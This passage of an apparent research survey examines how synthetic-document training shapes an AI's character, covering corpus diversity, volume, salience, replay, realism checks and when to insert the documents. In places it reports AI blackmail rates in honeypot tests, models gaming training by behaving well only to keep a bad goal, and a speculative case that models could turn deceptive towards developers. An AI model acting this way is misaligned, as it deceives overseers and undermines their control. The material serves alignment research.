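If Tilda became franker after training on the third corpus, the developer could not tell whether the cause was the diversity of the documents, the amount of text or the lack of ordinary text. The second corpus is the only one that changes diversity and nothing else.

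### Varied documents and paraphrases

In an experiment with false facts, Slocum and colleagues kept each corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. For the least diverse corpus, they instead used paraphrases of the universe context, which describes a world where the false fact is true.

Diversity made little difference to how well the models answered direct questions about the fact. A model that has read thousands of paraphrases of "bakers set the oven to 450 degrees" can repeat the figure. But it greatly improved answers to questions that depended on the fact without mentioning it. Some of these were about consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. Others called for a rough estimate, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which should be higher if the ovens run hotter.

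Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force a model to connect the new fact with the rest of its knowledge. Alternatively, a varied corpus may just cover more of the test questions. One of 40,000 documents may well discuss oven repairs, for example, which would leave the model less to infer. The two explanations have similar consequences for a developer, unless the aim is good behaviour in situations that no document covers.

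Paraphrases of the universe context differ from the documents in genre as well as diversity, since they are not news articles or textbook chapters. In a separate test with equal numbers of tokens, Slocum and colleagues found that documents taught false facts better than plain expository text did, so genre may explain some of the paraphrases' disadvantage. Comparisons among corpora with different numbers of document prompts avoid this problem and support the same conclusion about diversity.

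If the result carries over to character, a corpus that restates one paragraph about Tilda's frankness would teach the model to describe Tilda as frank. A corpus that also shows Tilda reviewing a novel, a training plan and a letter of resignation would be more likely to affect how the model responds to a wedding speech. This is an extrapolation, because Slocum and colleagues say their work on isolated facts does not cover values.

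Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence about diversity from alignment training itself, although they studied reinforcement learning rather than documents. They took a set of training environments in which users make harmful requests, left the users' messages unchanged, and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Models trained on a mixture that included the altered environments improved faster on the honeypots than models trained on the original ones, by a small but significant margin.

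### How many documents a fact needs

To measure the effect of volume, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief in the false fact usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens). At 10,000 documents, the models accepted the more plausible falsehoods in most direct tests. Adding more text further increased belief in the implausible ones and improved results on a harder test that described both the true and false versions to the model.

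A further experiment varied the number of distinct documents but kept the number of training steps the same, so smaller corpora were repeated more times. For plausible facts, a much smaller corpus worked about as well. For one of the implausible facts, agreement on open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000, each repeated about twenty times.

Repetition can therefore save money when the new claim conflicts with little in the model's earlier training data. A claim such as "AI assistants never try to avoid replacement" may need more distinct documents, because so much fiction contradicts it.

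### Anthropic's larger corpora

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on constitutional corpora of different sizes, up to about 350 million tokens, and then on a small set of chats and agent tasks. Models trained on larger corpora tended to do better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. The model trained on their large, story-heavy mixture still had a blackmail rate of 19%, which they expect a larger corpus to reduce.

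This is the most relevant evidence on volume for a developer with a real constitution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of volume, because the smaller corpora also differed in content and probably contained fewer kinds of document. A cleaner experiment would take random samples of, say, 30, 100 and 300 million tokens from one finished corpus. The smaller samples would still contain fewer distinct situations, so the developer would also need a set of corpora with the same subtypes at every size to separate volume from diversity.

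Anthropic's work with chat data shows how much the effect of extra text can depend on its content. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of scenarios resembling the honeypots, in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. With replies that included more careful reasoning about the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and expanding that dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

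The chats in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas achieved the same result with 3 million tokens. Better replies and a different kind of situation therefore mattered more than a roughly threefold increase in volume. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations in each dataset and got similar results, so differences in the number of conversations do not explain the findings.

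### Model size and volume in Dispatch

In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues varied both model size and text volume. They held the dose within midtraining at 50% and gave each control the same total amount of text, all of it ordinary. All the models then went through the ambiguous fine-tuning, in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

The table shows how often the models followed the charter when it later conflicted with price. Figures in brackets are for the controls.

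| Synthetic tokens read | Distinct tokens | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | GLM-4.5-Air, 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 0.25M | 11% (12%) | 18% (21%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5M | 1.25M | 11% (10%) | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | Not tested |
| 19M to 20M | About 5M | Not tested | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | 84% (53%) |
| 50M | 12.5M | 12% (9%) | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | Not tested |
| 190M | 47.5M | Not tested | Not tested | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
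| 1B | 250M | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 89% (no control) |

The documents had no visible effect on the model with 4 billion parameters at any volume. The model could learn the behaviour from demonstrations, and followed the charter in about 95% of cases when the fine-tuning examples openly favoured it, but it did not infer the motive from the documents.

Baines and colleagues say that midtraining never influenced this model, although one of their results may be an exception. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed it in 26% of cases, compared with 11% for its control. The documents may have had a latent effect that a few clear examples could bring out, but the result comes from a single training run.

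Results for the 12-billion-parameter model improved steadily with volume, but raising the volume from 190 million tokens to a billion made no difference for GLM-4.5-Air. GLM could still have improved, since it scored 98% or more when every fine-tuning example favoured the charter. The last increase also changed some of the models used to write the documents, so volume was not the only difference.

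Small differences in the table, such as the improvements of eight or ten points at 5 million tokens, could be noise. The controls for the 27-billion-parameter model ranged from 26% to 43%, even though none of them was trained on text about the charter. The improvements of more than 30 points at larger volumes are harder to explain as noise, even with one run per result. The smallest GLM run used an earlier training recipe, which weakens its comparison with the others.

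The corpora were nested, with each smaller one forming the beginning of the next. Every size included all the parts of the charter, but the charter corpus did not include all 68 document types until it reached 12.5 million distinct tokens, so diversity rose with volume up to that point. The smallest size had only about 250 documents, too few to cover the 2,448 combinations of subject and document type.

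The amount of text needed also depended on the behavior being taught. In the 27-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens about the charter increased charter-following by 36 percentage points over the control. With the same amount of text about profit-seeking clerks, the model chose the cheapest crew only three points more often than the control, though the control already tended to choose it. At 190 million tokens of profit documents the difference was 37 points, but more than half of it came from an unusually low score for the control.

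Small models may still be able to learn from synthetic documents, even though the 4-billion-parameter model failed. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that belief stayed level or grew stronger with size. Repeating a claim about cakes is probably easier for a model than inferring a motive from documents and applying it to a table of crews. A developer who tests a character corpus on a small model to save money could therefore see good recall but wrongly conclude that the corpus has no effect on conduct.

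### When the subject appears where it does not belong

Training on many documents about one subject can make a model bring that subject up too often. Slocum and colleagues call this increased salience. They trained a model to believe that an advisory committee had unanimously approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model used treatments like Relyvrio as an example. When another user wanted help with emotional scenes for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it invented a doctor who reviews the drug's trial results and whose sister had died of ALS.

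These answers would be odd even if the approval had been real, so Slocum and colleagues counted every mention of the subject, whether or not the model repeated the false claim. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked what it was. Some models named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. The models seem to have responded to the subject's prominence rather than to the claim's falsity.

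For a character corpus, the equivalent would be a Tilda that explains its commitment to frankness when asked for a soup recipe. Baines and colleagues tested for a similar problem by asking their charter-trained models how to choose between two equally qualified nurses and checking whether the answer borrowed rules about deferrals and registry ranks.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias inside models. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to its fine-tuning and compared the activations on the first few tokens with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They turned the average difference into a list of related words. For a model trained on false baking advice, the list included words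 such as "Culinary". Adding the difference back into the model's activations made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated requests.

An AI investigator that could see these traces identified the general subject of the training 91% of the time across 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had implanted facts. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so 39% of the time, even with ten times as many questions.

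The researchers suspect that the models overfit. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by predicting baking content in every context, because that prediction is never wrong during training. The researchers tested this by removing the learned bias from the activations. The models then became worse at predicting the baking documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. Results for the third were unclear because fine-tuning had changed its activations more.

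A character corpus covers more topics than a corpus about cakes, but if every document mentions Tilda, it can still lead the model to expect the same subject everywhere. Varying the subject may help here too. Anthropic includes stories about other AIs and documents that stray from the constitution, which gives the model less reason to form that expectation.

### Replay and the masked tag

The usual remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes ordinary pretraining text with the synthetic documents. With one-to-one replay, half of the training text is ordinary, so the model can no longer reduce its loss by predicting Tilda in every text.

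Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 web documents, and their models brought up the implanted subject less often. Baines and colleagues matched the number of tokens instead. The two methods give different shares of synthetic tokens when document lengths differ. If each synthetic document has 500 tokens and each web page has 1,000, matching the number of documents makes 33% of the tokens synthetic, rather than 50%.

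A smaller amount of replay may be enough to remove much of the bias. *Narrow Finetuning* tested ratios of synthetic to web documents from 10:1 to 1:2, and even the smallest amount of web text significantly weakened the traces. At 1:1, the investigating models' average grade was no higher than the grade for identifying the general subject. At 1:2, adding the activation difference had almost no effect.

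In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the smallest amount of replay removed the traces almost completely but also weakened belief in the implanted facts. Belief weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. The number of synthetic documents stayed at 40,000 throughout, so the weaker belief did not come from training on fewer of them. Replay also makes training longer, and a one-to-one mixture roughly doubles the amount of text.

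Slocum and colleagues got better results by adding a short tag to the beginning of each synthetic document. They masked the tag, which means that they left its own tokens out of the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model learns to predict each synthetic document from the tag that precedes it, but does not learn to produce the tag. Because ordinary documents have no tag, the model can associate the subject with the tag instead of expecting the subject everywhere. It still learns the content of the synthetic documents and can use it when answering relevant questions.

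The tag worked best together with replay of web text. Without the web text, the model mentioned the subject more often, and including the tag in the loss weakened belief in the fact. The researchers also tried masking the first third of each document, or starting each document with a summary or an invented request for it, and some of these alternatives weakened belief. Reducing the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 made the subject much less prominent but also weakened belief. None of the measures fully solved the problem, since models trained with both the tag and replay still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

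A tag of this kind never appears in conversation, so the documents' subject is less likely to intrude there. Minder and colleagues place a marker before their first-person reflections for almost the opposite purpose, and that marker does reappear in conversation. The tag might also make Tilda less frank in ordinary conversations. Slocum and colleagues found that such a tag had little effect on how deeply the model believed a fact, but they did not test values.

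Replay is also meant to preserve general abilities. After training GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million synthetic tokens with one-to-one replay, Baines and colleagues found that its score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed. The model followed instructions slightly less well, refused somewhat more harmless requests, and had less consistent preferences. These tests came after all the later fine-tuning and did not include a model trained without replay, so they do not show how much replay helped.

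### Corpus sizes across studies

The sizes of published corpora differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

| Study | Models | Synthetic tokens | What the text was meant to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues, Dispatch | 4B to 110B | 0.25M to 250M distinct, read four times | Choice of crew |
| Slocum and colleagues | Mainly Llama 70B | About 20M; belief emerged at 1M to 5M | Belief in a single false fact |
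| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Llama 8B | 5.12M | Concern for animals in written answers |
| Li and colleagues, scaling tests | Qwen 32B models | 41M | Behaviour in honeypots |
| Hu and colleagues | Includes a Claude Haiku base model | 92.3M and 149.9M | Rate of reward hacking |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet and Haiku models | 14M to about 350M | Knowledge of the constitution; behaviour in honeypots |
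| Minder and colleagues | 3B, from scratch | About 2.7B | Choices under a constitution; resistance to jailbreaks |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B, from scratch | About 5.5B | Choices in dilemmas about AI conduct |

These numbers do not establish a general minimum. Most are amounts the researchers chose, and a study that succeeded with 41 million tokens may have needed only 10 million. To find a minimum, researchers have to test corpora too small to work, as Slocum and colleagues and Baines and colleagues did. Even those two studies found different minimums, because one taught single facts and the other taught a motive that the model had to apply.

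The largest corpora come from projects that trained models from scratch, where even billions of synthetic tokens are a small share of the text. In a separate training stage, far fewer synthetic tokens can make up a much larger share, so total token counts are not directly comparable.

A developer can look for the minimum volume for its own model by training copies on nested portions of one corpus, keeping the proportion of replay and the subtypes the same in each. For Tilda, the test should include cases that the documents never describe, such as the wedding speech.

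## Realism, consistency and quality checks

Nobody can read tens of thousands of documents about Tilda, so a developer has to decide what an automated reviewer should check. Telling it to make sure the documents are realistic is too vague, because researchers use "realistic" for at least four different properties.

| Property | Meaning | How the Tilda corpus could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Surface realism | The text looks as if a person wrote it | A column contains the placeholder "[Name Here]" |
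| Credibility | The apparent source seems trustworthy | An anonymous poster, rather than a professor of accounting, vouches for Tilda |
| Consistency | The text agrees with the constitution and with the other documents | In one story, Tilda praises a hopeless plan to keep the baker happy |
| Balance | No pattern is far too common in the corpus as a whole | In a third of the columns, a baker is furious with Tilda until she realises it was right |

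A reviewer can judge surface realism and credibility from a single document. To check consistency, the reviewer also needs the constitution and ideally some of the other documents. The reviewer can detect a lack of balance only by looking at many documents together.

The properties can also conflict. Real web pages contradict each other and get facts about AI wrong, so a perfect imitation of the web would include columns in which Tilda flatters people. A professor's endorsement may make a column more credible, but if the professor never gave it, the column includes a false claim.

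### Which revisions strengthen a belief

Slocum and colleagues tested several of these properties separately in their work on false facts. They started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the universe context, supported it only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing such as unfilled placeholders. Claude then revised the documents in several ways, each targeting a different feature.

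Making the documents more consistent with the universe context and reinforcing that context more clearly and directly both substantially strengthened the model's belief in the false fact. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

In the baking example, a vague document might mention that a hotel uses very hot ovens, while a direct one gives the temperature as 450 degrees. A vague document about Tilda might call it "a breath of fresh air", while a direct one would report that Tilda told the baker her takings wouldn't cover the rent.

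The edits probably overlapped, since clarifying a vague passage can also remove a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues also tested only isolated facts, not values. Consistency may matter even more for character, because a model is unlikely to learn that Tilda is frank from a corpus in which Tilda is frank only half the time. But that is an argument by analogy, and no published experiment seems to have repeated these revisions on a character corpus.

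In a separate test, one round of critique and revision strengthened belief, but a second round either made no difference or weakened it slightly.

Slocum and colleagues also asked models to rate how machine-generated the documents looked. Before any training on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B rated them as highly synthetic on most subjects, often almost as synthetic as documents that began with a warning that they were. It still came to believe many of the claims after training on them. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the documents as more synthetic after revision, even though the revision was partly meant to remove signs of machine writing.

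After training, the models rated documents on the subject they were trained on as more realistic than the original Llama did. For some plausible facts, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web text. Developers should therefore not use a model already trained on a corpus to judge that corpus's realism.

### Professors and anonymous posters

To test credibility, Slocum and colleagues made four altered versions of their finished corpus. One replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known real ones, another replaced them with believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other signs of authority. None of these three changes affected how strongly the model believed the false fact.

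The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which weakened belief on some tests. The effect was largest on a test that gives the model highly technical descriptions of the true and false versions. The change also made many documents more generic, so the loss of technical language may not fully explain the weaker belief.

Earlier work had suggested a different result. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) presented evidence that models learn during training to give more weight to documents that seem reliable.

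Models respond to a source's credibility when they read a claim in a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a false claim swayed models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models clearly preferred the more credible sources when their prompts contained conflicting information.

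The difference may arise because a model reading a prompt can compare the sources in it, whereas in next-token training, predicting the claim lowers the loss whoever makes it. Slocum and colleagues' documents also all supported the same claim, so the professor and the anonymous poster never contradicted each other. Credibility might matter more in a corpus where the two disagreed about Tilda.

### Anthropic's bans on invented details

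In its prompts, Anthropic asks for extremely realistic documents but bans many of the details that writers use to make a text seem real. Kutasov and colleagues publish these prompts with reasons for most of the bans.

Documents must not cite people with credentials, because the person either doesn't exist or never made the statement. They should also leave out dates and authors' names, which add little realism and may introduce contradictions. If Tilda's developer published its constitution in March according to one column and in September according to another, the model has to learn two conflicting dates that have nothing to do with Tilda's character.

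Documents may not include links to invented websites or placeholders such as "[CITATION HERE]", because these are obvious fabrications. A document may, however, begin without a title or introduction, like an extract from something longer.

The bans also protect the model's general knowledge. The reviewing model must be especially critical of detailed claims about people, places and events, because training on false ones could make the finished model hallucinate. A document may still present itself as a blog post from Anthropic or an unnamed organisation.

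To reduce repetition, the drafting prompt tells Claude to avoid seven common names (Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily) and to choose a more unusual and memorable name if a story needs one. Although a baker called Sarah Chen is realistic in a single story, a collection with ten thousand of them would be unrealistic. The ban may lead Claude to overuse other names instead, so a developer would need to count the names again afterwards.

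Anthropic has not published an ablation of these bans. Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that the bans do little harm, since impressive names did not strengthen belief and contradictions weakened it.

### Rewriting and filtering

The best evidence for rewriting comes from Anthropic's advice dataset, which consists of chats about users' ethical dilemmas. Its pipeline includes two rewriting steps. First, Claude improves the prompt, for example by making the user's message less tidy or removing a self-introduction that a real person would be unlikely to write. Second, Claude rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the assistant's reply to follow that section more closely.

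Kutasov and colleagues removed each step in turn and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the resulting data.

| Training data | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as it was) | 22% |
| Full pipeline | About 1% |
| Prompts not rewritten | 2% |
| Replies not rewritten | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, but without rewritten replies the dataset had almost no effect. The model that wrote the first drafts already had a system prompt encouraging replies in line with the constitution. Revising the drafts with the constitution at hand evidently caught problems that the prompt had not prevented.

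As with false facts, agreement with the source text mattered far more than a natural style. But prompts would matter less in this experiment for a simpler reason, since chat training usually leaves the user's message out of the loss, whereas document training covers the whole text.

The nineteenfold difference may therefore not apply to documents, where the measured benefits of revision have been smaller. It may not apply to newer models either, because Sonnet 4 wrote these replies and Kutasov and colleagues expect more recent models to be able to draft and rewrite in one step.

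In the researchers' other experiments, filtering reduced misbehaviour less than rewriting did. Training on honeypot-like scenarios with replies that a judge model had selected for good behaviour reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. The researchers also selected replies with the preference model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but this worked even less well, probably because that model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

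Filtering can only select from the drafts available, so it also matters which model writes them. For the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 rather than the larger Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

Unrealistic prompts can do damage through the replies they produce. Some of Anthropic's system prompts claimed that the assistant had access to information it had no tool to retrieve. The assistant usually responded by rejecting the premise, so training on that reply would have taught the model to dispute its instructions rather than handle the dilemma. Google DeepMind's team looks for a similar problem by generating a reply without special instructions. If the reply is full of platitudes, the team may change the prompt so that the assistant has to engage with the details.

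### Patterns across a whole corpus

Gemini learned to ask for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" because so many of its training examples contained requests for clarification. According to Google DeepMind's team, if nearly all the examples show situations that call for a trait, the model can achieve a low loss by learning to show the trait everywhere.

A simple calculation shows why frequency matters. Suppose a fraction f of the replies begin with a request for clarification, and the model gives such an opening the probability q. If nothing in the user's message helps the model predict which opening comes next, its average loss on this choice is

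−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

Training loss is lowest when the model asks for clarification as often as its training examples do. If every example asks for clarification, training therefore pushes the model towards always asking. Adding ordinary chats lowers that frequency. One team found that mixing them in helped a lot, while fine-tuning an already trained model on synthetic chats alone was much more likely to cause strange behaviour.

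To find excessive patterns before training, the team built a procedure with three steps:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns in their structure, rhetoric or behaviour.
2. **Cluster.** The patterns from different scans are compared, duplicates are merged, and any pattern that appeared in only one scan is dropped.
3. **Count.** Each remaining pattern becomes a question for a grading model, which counts matches in a larger sample. A loose threshold includes weak matches and a strict one only clear cases.

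A scan of the Tilda corpus might turn up many replies that start by praising the user's courage. Counting them would then show whether they make up 3% or 30% of all replies.

The team used the procedure to investigate why a model was doing worse on the test in which a client tries to get a therapist to endorse delusions. Many of the training replies opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this led the model to accept the user's beliefs too. Another common opening stated directly that the user's premise was right or wrong. Each pattern appeared in more than 20% of the data, so the team removed the examples containing either one and retrained the model.

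| Opening removed from the data | Frequency in replies after training on all the data | Frequency after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement or disagreement with the premise | 52% | 41% |
| Validation of the user's feelings | 26% | 20% |

Both filtered models endorsed delusions about as often as the model trained on all the data, and all three did much better than a model trained without synthetic data. The experiment therefore did not support the team's suspicion about emotional validation, but it showed that a model can pick up a habit from synthetic data without any change in its score on the relevant test. Most of each habit remained after filtering, so the removed examples were probably not its only source.

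In the midtraining documents, the procedure helped the team find a plot it calls the "conversion arc", in which a character criticises something Gemini did, then realises that Gemini was right. The team thinks this sent a muddled signal, perhaps because much of the text argues against the behaviour it is supposed to teach. The column about the baker has a mild version of this plot, since she is cross for an evening before anyone defends the assistant. One such column is harmless, but if most of the corpus were like this, the model could learn that frankness usually looks like a mistake at first.

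The team added the conversion arc to a list of patterns that its generation and rewriting prompts forbid. The list also includes "propaganda", meaning generic corporate praise of the model with too little evidence. The team expects other language models to produce different unwanted patterns, so another developer would need to compile its own list.

The team tested only the removal of the two chat openings with an ablation, not the pattern search or the stricter rules for documents.

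Slocum and colleagues compared their synthetic documents with web text and found that words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents. The comparison is useful because a raw count cannot show whether a pattern is too common. When the researchers asked the trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact. A corpus that keeps calling Tilda "surprisingly honest" could likewise teach the model that honesty is unusual in an AI.

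### Why the findings on realism seem to conflict

Slocum and colleagues found that realism mattered little, while Google DeepMind's team lists "stricter realism controls" among the changes that seemed to help. They disagree mostly because they use "realism" to mean different things. Slocum and colleagues tested surface realism, such as the absence of placeholders. The DeepMind team banned plots that a human could easily have written but that appeared too often or gave mixed messages, so its controls improved what this report calls balance and consistency.

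The two groups also had different goals. Slocum and colleagues measured whether a model believed a claim, and a model could learn that Gemini is frank from a thousand conversion arcs. The DeepMind team cared about how the model behaved, including habits that a test of belief would miss.

This interpretation fits the evidence but isn't proven. The finding about surface realism comes from a controlled experiment on facts, whereas the value of the stricter controls is a practitioner's impression. The DeepMind team also asks its reviewing model to make documents more natural, and no experiment has isolated the effect of that step. Anthropic's first set of stories was plainly fictional and still reduced misbehaviour, which is some further evidence that documents needn't pass for real ones.

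A developer with a limited budget should therefore check documents against the constitution first, then search the corpus for repeated patterns, and only then work on making each document look human.

### Could the documents teach distrust?

A more capable model might recognise the documents as planted and draw conclusions about whoever planted them. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (Variengien, June 2026) raises this objection, which it calls speculative, to the work of Anthropic and of Tice and colleagues.

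Synthetic documents describe things that no other text in the training data mentions. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, so they should be able to identify these documents as fabrications. Work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that models might then learn from them differently.

Variengien worries mainly about the character the model would form. Many fictional stories feature children whose parents raise them on a false picture of the world and who rebel when they discover the truth. A model that notices a mass of planted documents, and has also read about researchers' efforts to control AI, might conclude that the rebelling child's role fits its situation. It could then become deceptive towards its developer while appearing well behaved. Variengien prefers honest training data and gives Claude's constitution as an example, because it sets out principles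 without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One pointed out that there is no evidence for this kind of resentment, and argued that a model with a good initial character is less likely to resent its earlier training than a neutral model is to resent later attempts to change it. The same reader suggested telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. Variengien agreed that this would take little effort and was worth doing.

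Another reader doubted that a model would be aware of its situation during pretraining. If it became aware later, it would have to remember the documents in detail and distinguish them from the other synthetic text it had read. By then the documents might already have given later training a good starting point. The reader also questioned why a model would expect its training data to be natural, since cost and availability always affect what a developer includes. Variengien replied that documents about well-behaved AIs interfere with a model's picture of the world, while synthetic data for teaching skills does not.

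Slocum and colleagues ran the most relevant tests. In one, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning, then used that method to implant false facts. In another, they put the post in the system prompt of a model already trained on the false documents. Neither approach weakened the model's belief in the false facts.

They also labelled the documents as false. In one warning, they stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. In a longer one, they identified the false claims, and in another they introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, even though it could easily recognise the documents as false when asked.

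An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats whose system prompt listed the false facts and told it to act as if they were true, the model did not believe them once the prompt was removed. The same approach in documents was less effective at preventing belief, though it still worked for the most implausible facts. They suspect that the model learned the claims as part of a role and kept them separate from what it says when answering truthfully.

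These results are encouraging for honest labels, but the wording could matter. A label such as "A language model wrote this story to show how Tilda's developer hopes it will behave" describes the text's origin, whereas a model trained with the label "Pretend to be the assistant in this story" might learn to treat Tilda's frankness as an act. Neither label has been tested on a character corpus.

Some evidence also suggests that models represent planted false claims differently from true ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate true from false statements using the model's activations. They included the implanted true facts as a control, so that the probes would not simply detect synthetic text. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events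 after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers warn that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The probes may have relied partly on the documents' unusual use of words expressing surprise.

Variengien argues that larger models with a more coherent picture of the world might treat documents about good AIs the way Llama treats its most implausible facts. Slocum and colleagues' corpora contained about 20 million tokens, far fewer than the billions used in pretraining, so their results may not hold at that scale. They also measured belief rather than trust.

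Researchers could test whether a model behaves worse after learning how its training documents were made. They could train several copies of a model on the same character corpus, some with honest labels and some without, and compare them with a copy trained on ordinary text. They would show each copy samples of its own training documents, explain how the developer made them, and measure whether it became less honest with the developer or behaved worse in honeypots. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the risk grows with capability.

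## The point of insertion: pretraining, midtraining or fine-tuning

Once the corpus about Tilda is finished, the developer has to decide when to train the model on it. The documents can go into pretraining from the first step, into midtraining, into a separate stage before chat training, or into the fine-tuning of a finished chat model. Most of the experiments described so far used a separate stage. Only a few studies have compared these options.

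### Arguments for early and late insertion

With early insertion, the model would learn Tilda's values alongside everything else, reading about frankness in many settings while it was still learning what leases and banks are. Minder and colleagues point out that pretraining covers a far broader range of contexts than post-training, and suspect that good behaviour needs this breadth to generalise. They also cite evidence that training is path-dependent, meaning that what a model learns early can affect it long afterwards.

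Tice and colleagues give another reason. A model that picks up a bad goal early in post-training might detect that it is in training and behave well only to keep training from changing the goal. Starting post-training with values close to the intended ones could make this less likely, though they have not tested this.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) shows that models begin to represent character very early in pretraining. The study used saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, the model wrote as a character with a trait, such as malice or flattery, and as a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a persona vector, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model show more of the trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22%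 of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the finished chat model.

The researchers didn't vary the point in training at which the model read any text, so this is only indirect evidence for early insertion. It could even support late insertion, since a pretrained model would already represent the traits that late documents are meant to strengthen. The vectors also kept changing, and the earliest ones pointed in a noticeably different direction from those at the end of pretraining.

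The main argument for late insertion is cost. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Tilda's developer might find that its documents had made Tilda harsh. It would then have to pay for a whole new run if it had inserted them from the start, but only for a repeat of the last stage if it had inserted them late. The documents would cost the same to write in either case.

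Late documents are also more recent when chat training begins, so the model has had less time to forget them.

### The same reflections early, late or twice

Minder and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, using first-person reflections inserted into web documents. They trained five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and five of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one version had ordinary pretraining, and another left harmful documents out of the loss. The other three trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, at the end, or both. They then gave all five versions the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

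A fair test of timing requires training the early and late models on the same text. The table shows how the researchers did this, using the forum thread about the café lease as an example.

| Version | What counts towards the loss in the main run | What counts in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The thread and the reflection | Nothing further from this thread |
| Late | The thread | The reflection |
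| Both | The thread and the reflection | The reflection again |

The thread appears a second time in the late model's final stage, but only as context for predicting the reflection. The early and late models therefore learn to predict the same tokens over all of training. The model that gets the reflections at both points trains on each of them twice, so repetition could explain any advantage it has.

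According to the paper's main text, all the annotated documents were used again in the final stage, but an appendix mentions only the harmful ones. The step counts are consistent with the main text. At the larger scale, the final stage processed about 70 million sequences with at most one annotated document in each, which is enough for all 51.4 million documents.

Matching the loss left other differences between the early and late models. The late stage at the larger scale took 72,895 training steps, compared with 25,431 for the ordinary cooldown it replaced, because the researchers did not pack several annotated documents into one sequence. The learning rate also fell to zero during this stage, whereas the early model learned from most of its reflections at the peak rate. A falling learning rate is normal at the end of a run, but the extra steps are a side effect of this implementation.

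The next table gives the advantage of early over late insertion after fine-tuning.

| Test | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution test, all questions | About 9 points | About the same |
| Constitution test, hard questions | About 7 points | About 14 points |
| Misaligned choices in moral dilemmas | About 4 points fewer | About 19 points fewer |
| Successful jailbreaks | No advantage | No advantage |

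The hard questions are the 217, out of 678, that a small reference model usually got wrong without seeing the constitution. In one question, the organiser of a composting scheme wants more households to join. The correct option is to share the evidence and let people decide, and the wrong options include enrolling everyone automatically, giving each household a present before asking, and shaming those that have not joined. On the full test, the larger early model scored 66.7% and the model with ordinary pretraining scored 55.2%. Late insertion made very little difference.

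The training never targeted the moral dilemmas. In one of them, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results and has to choose between reporting this and keeping the drug available. Late insertion did not reduce misaligned choices in the larger model. Early insertion also led the larger model to rank truthfulness and justice highest, while the models without early reflections favoured learning and creativity.

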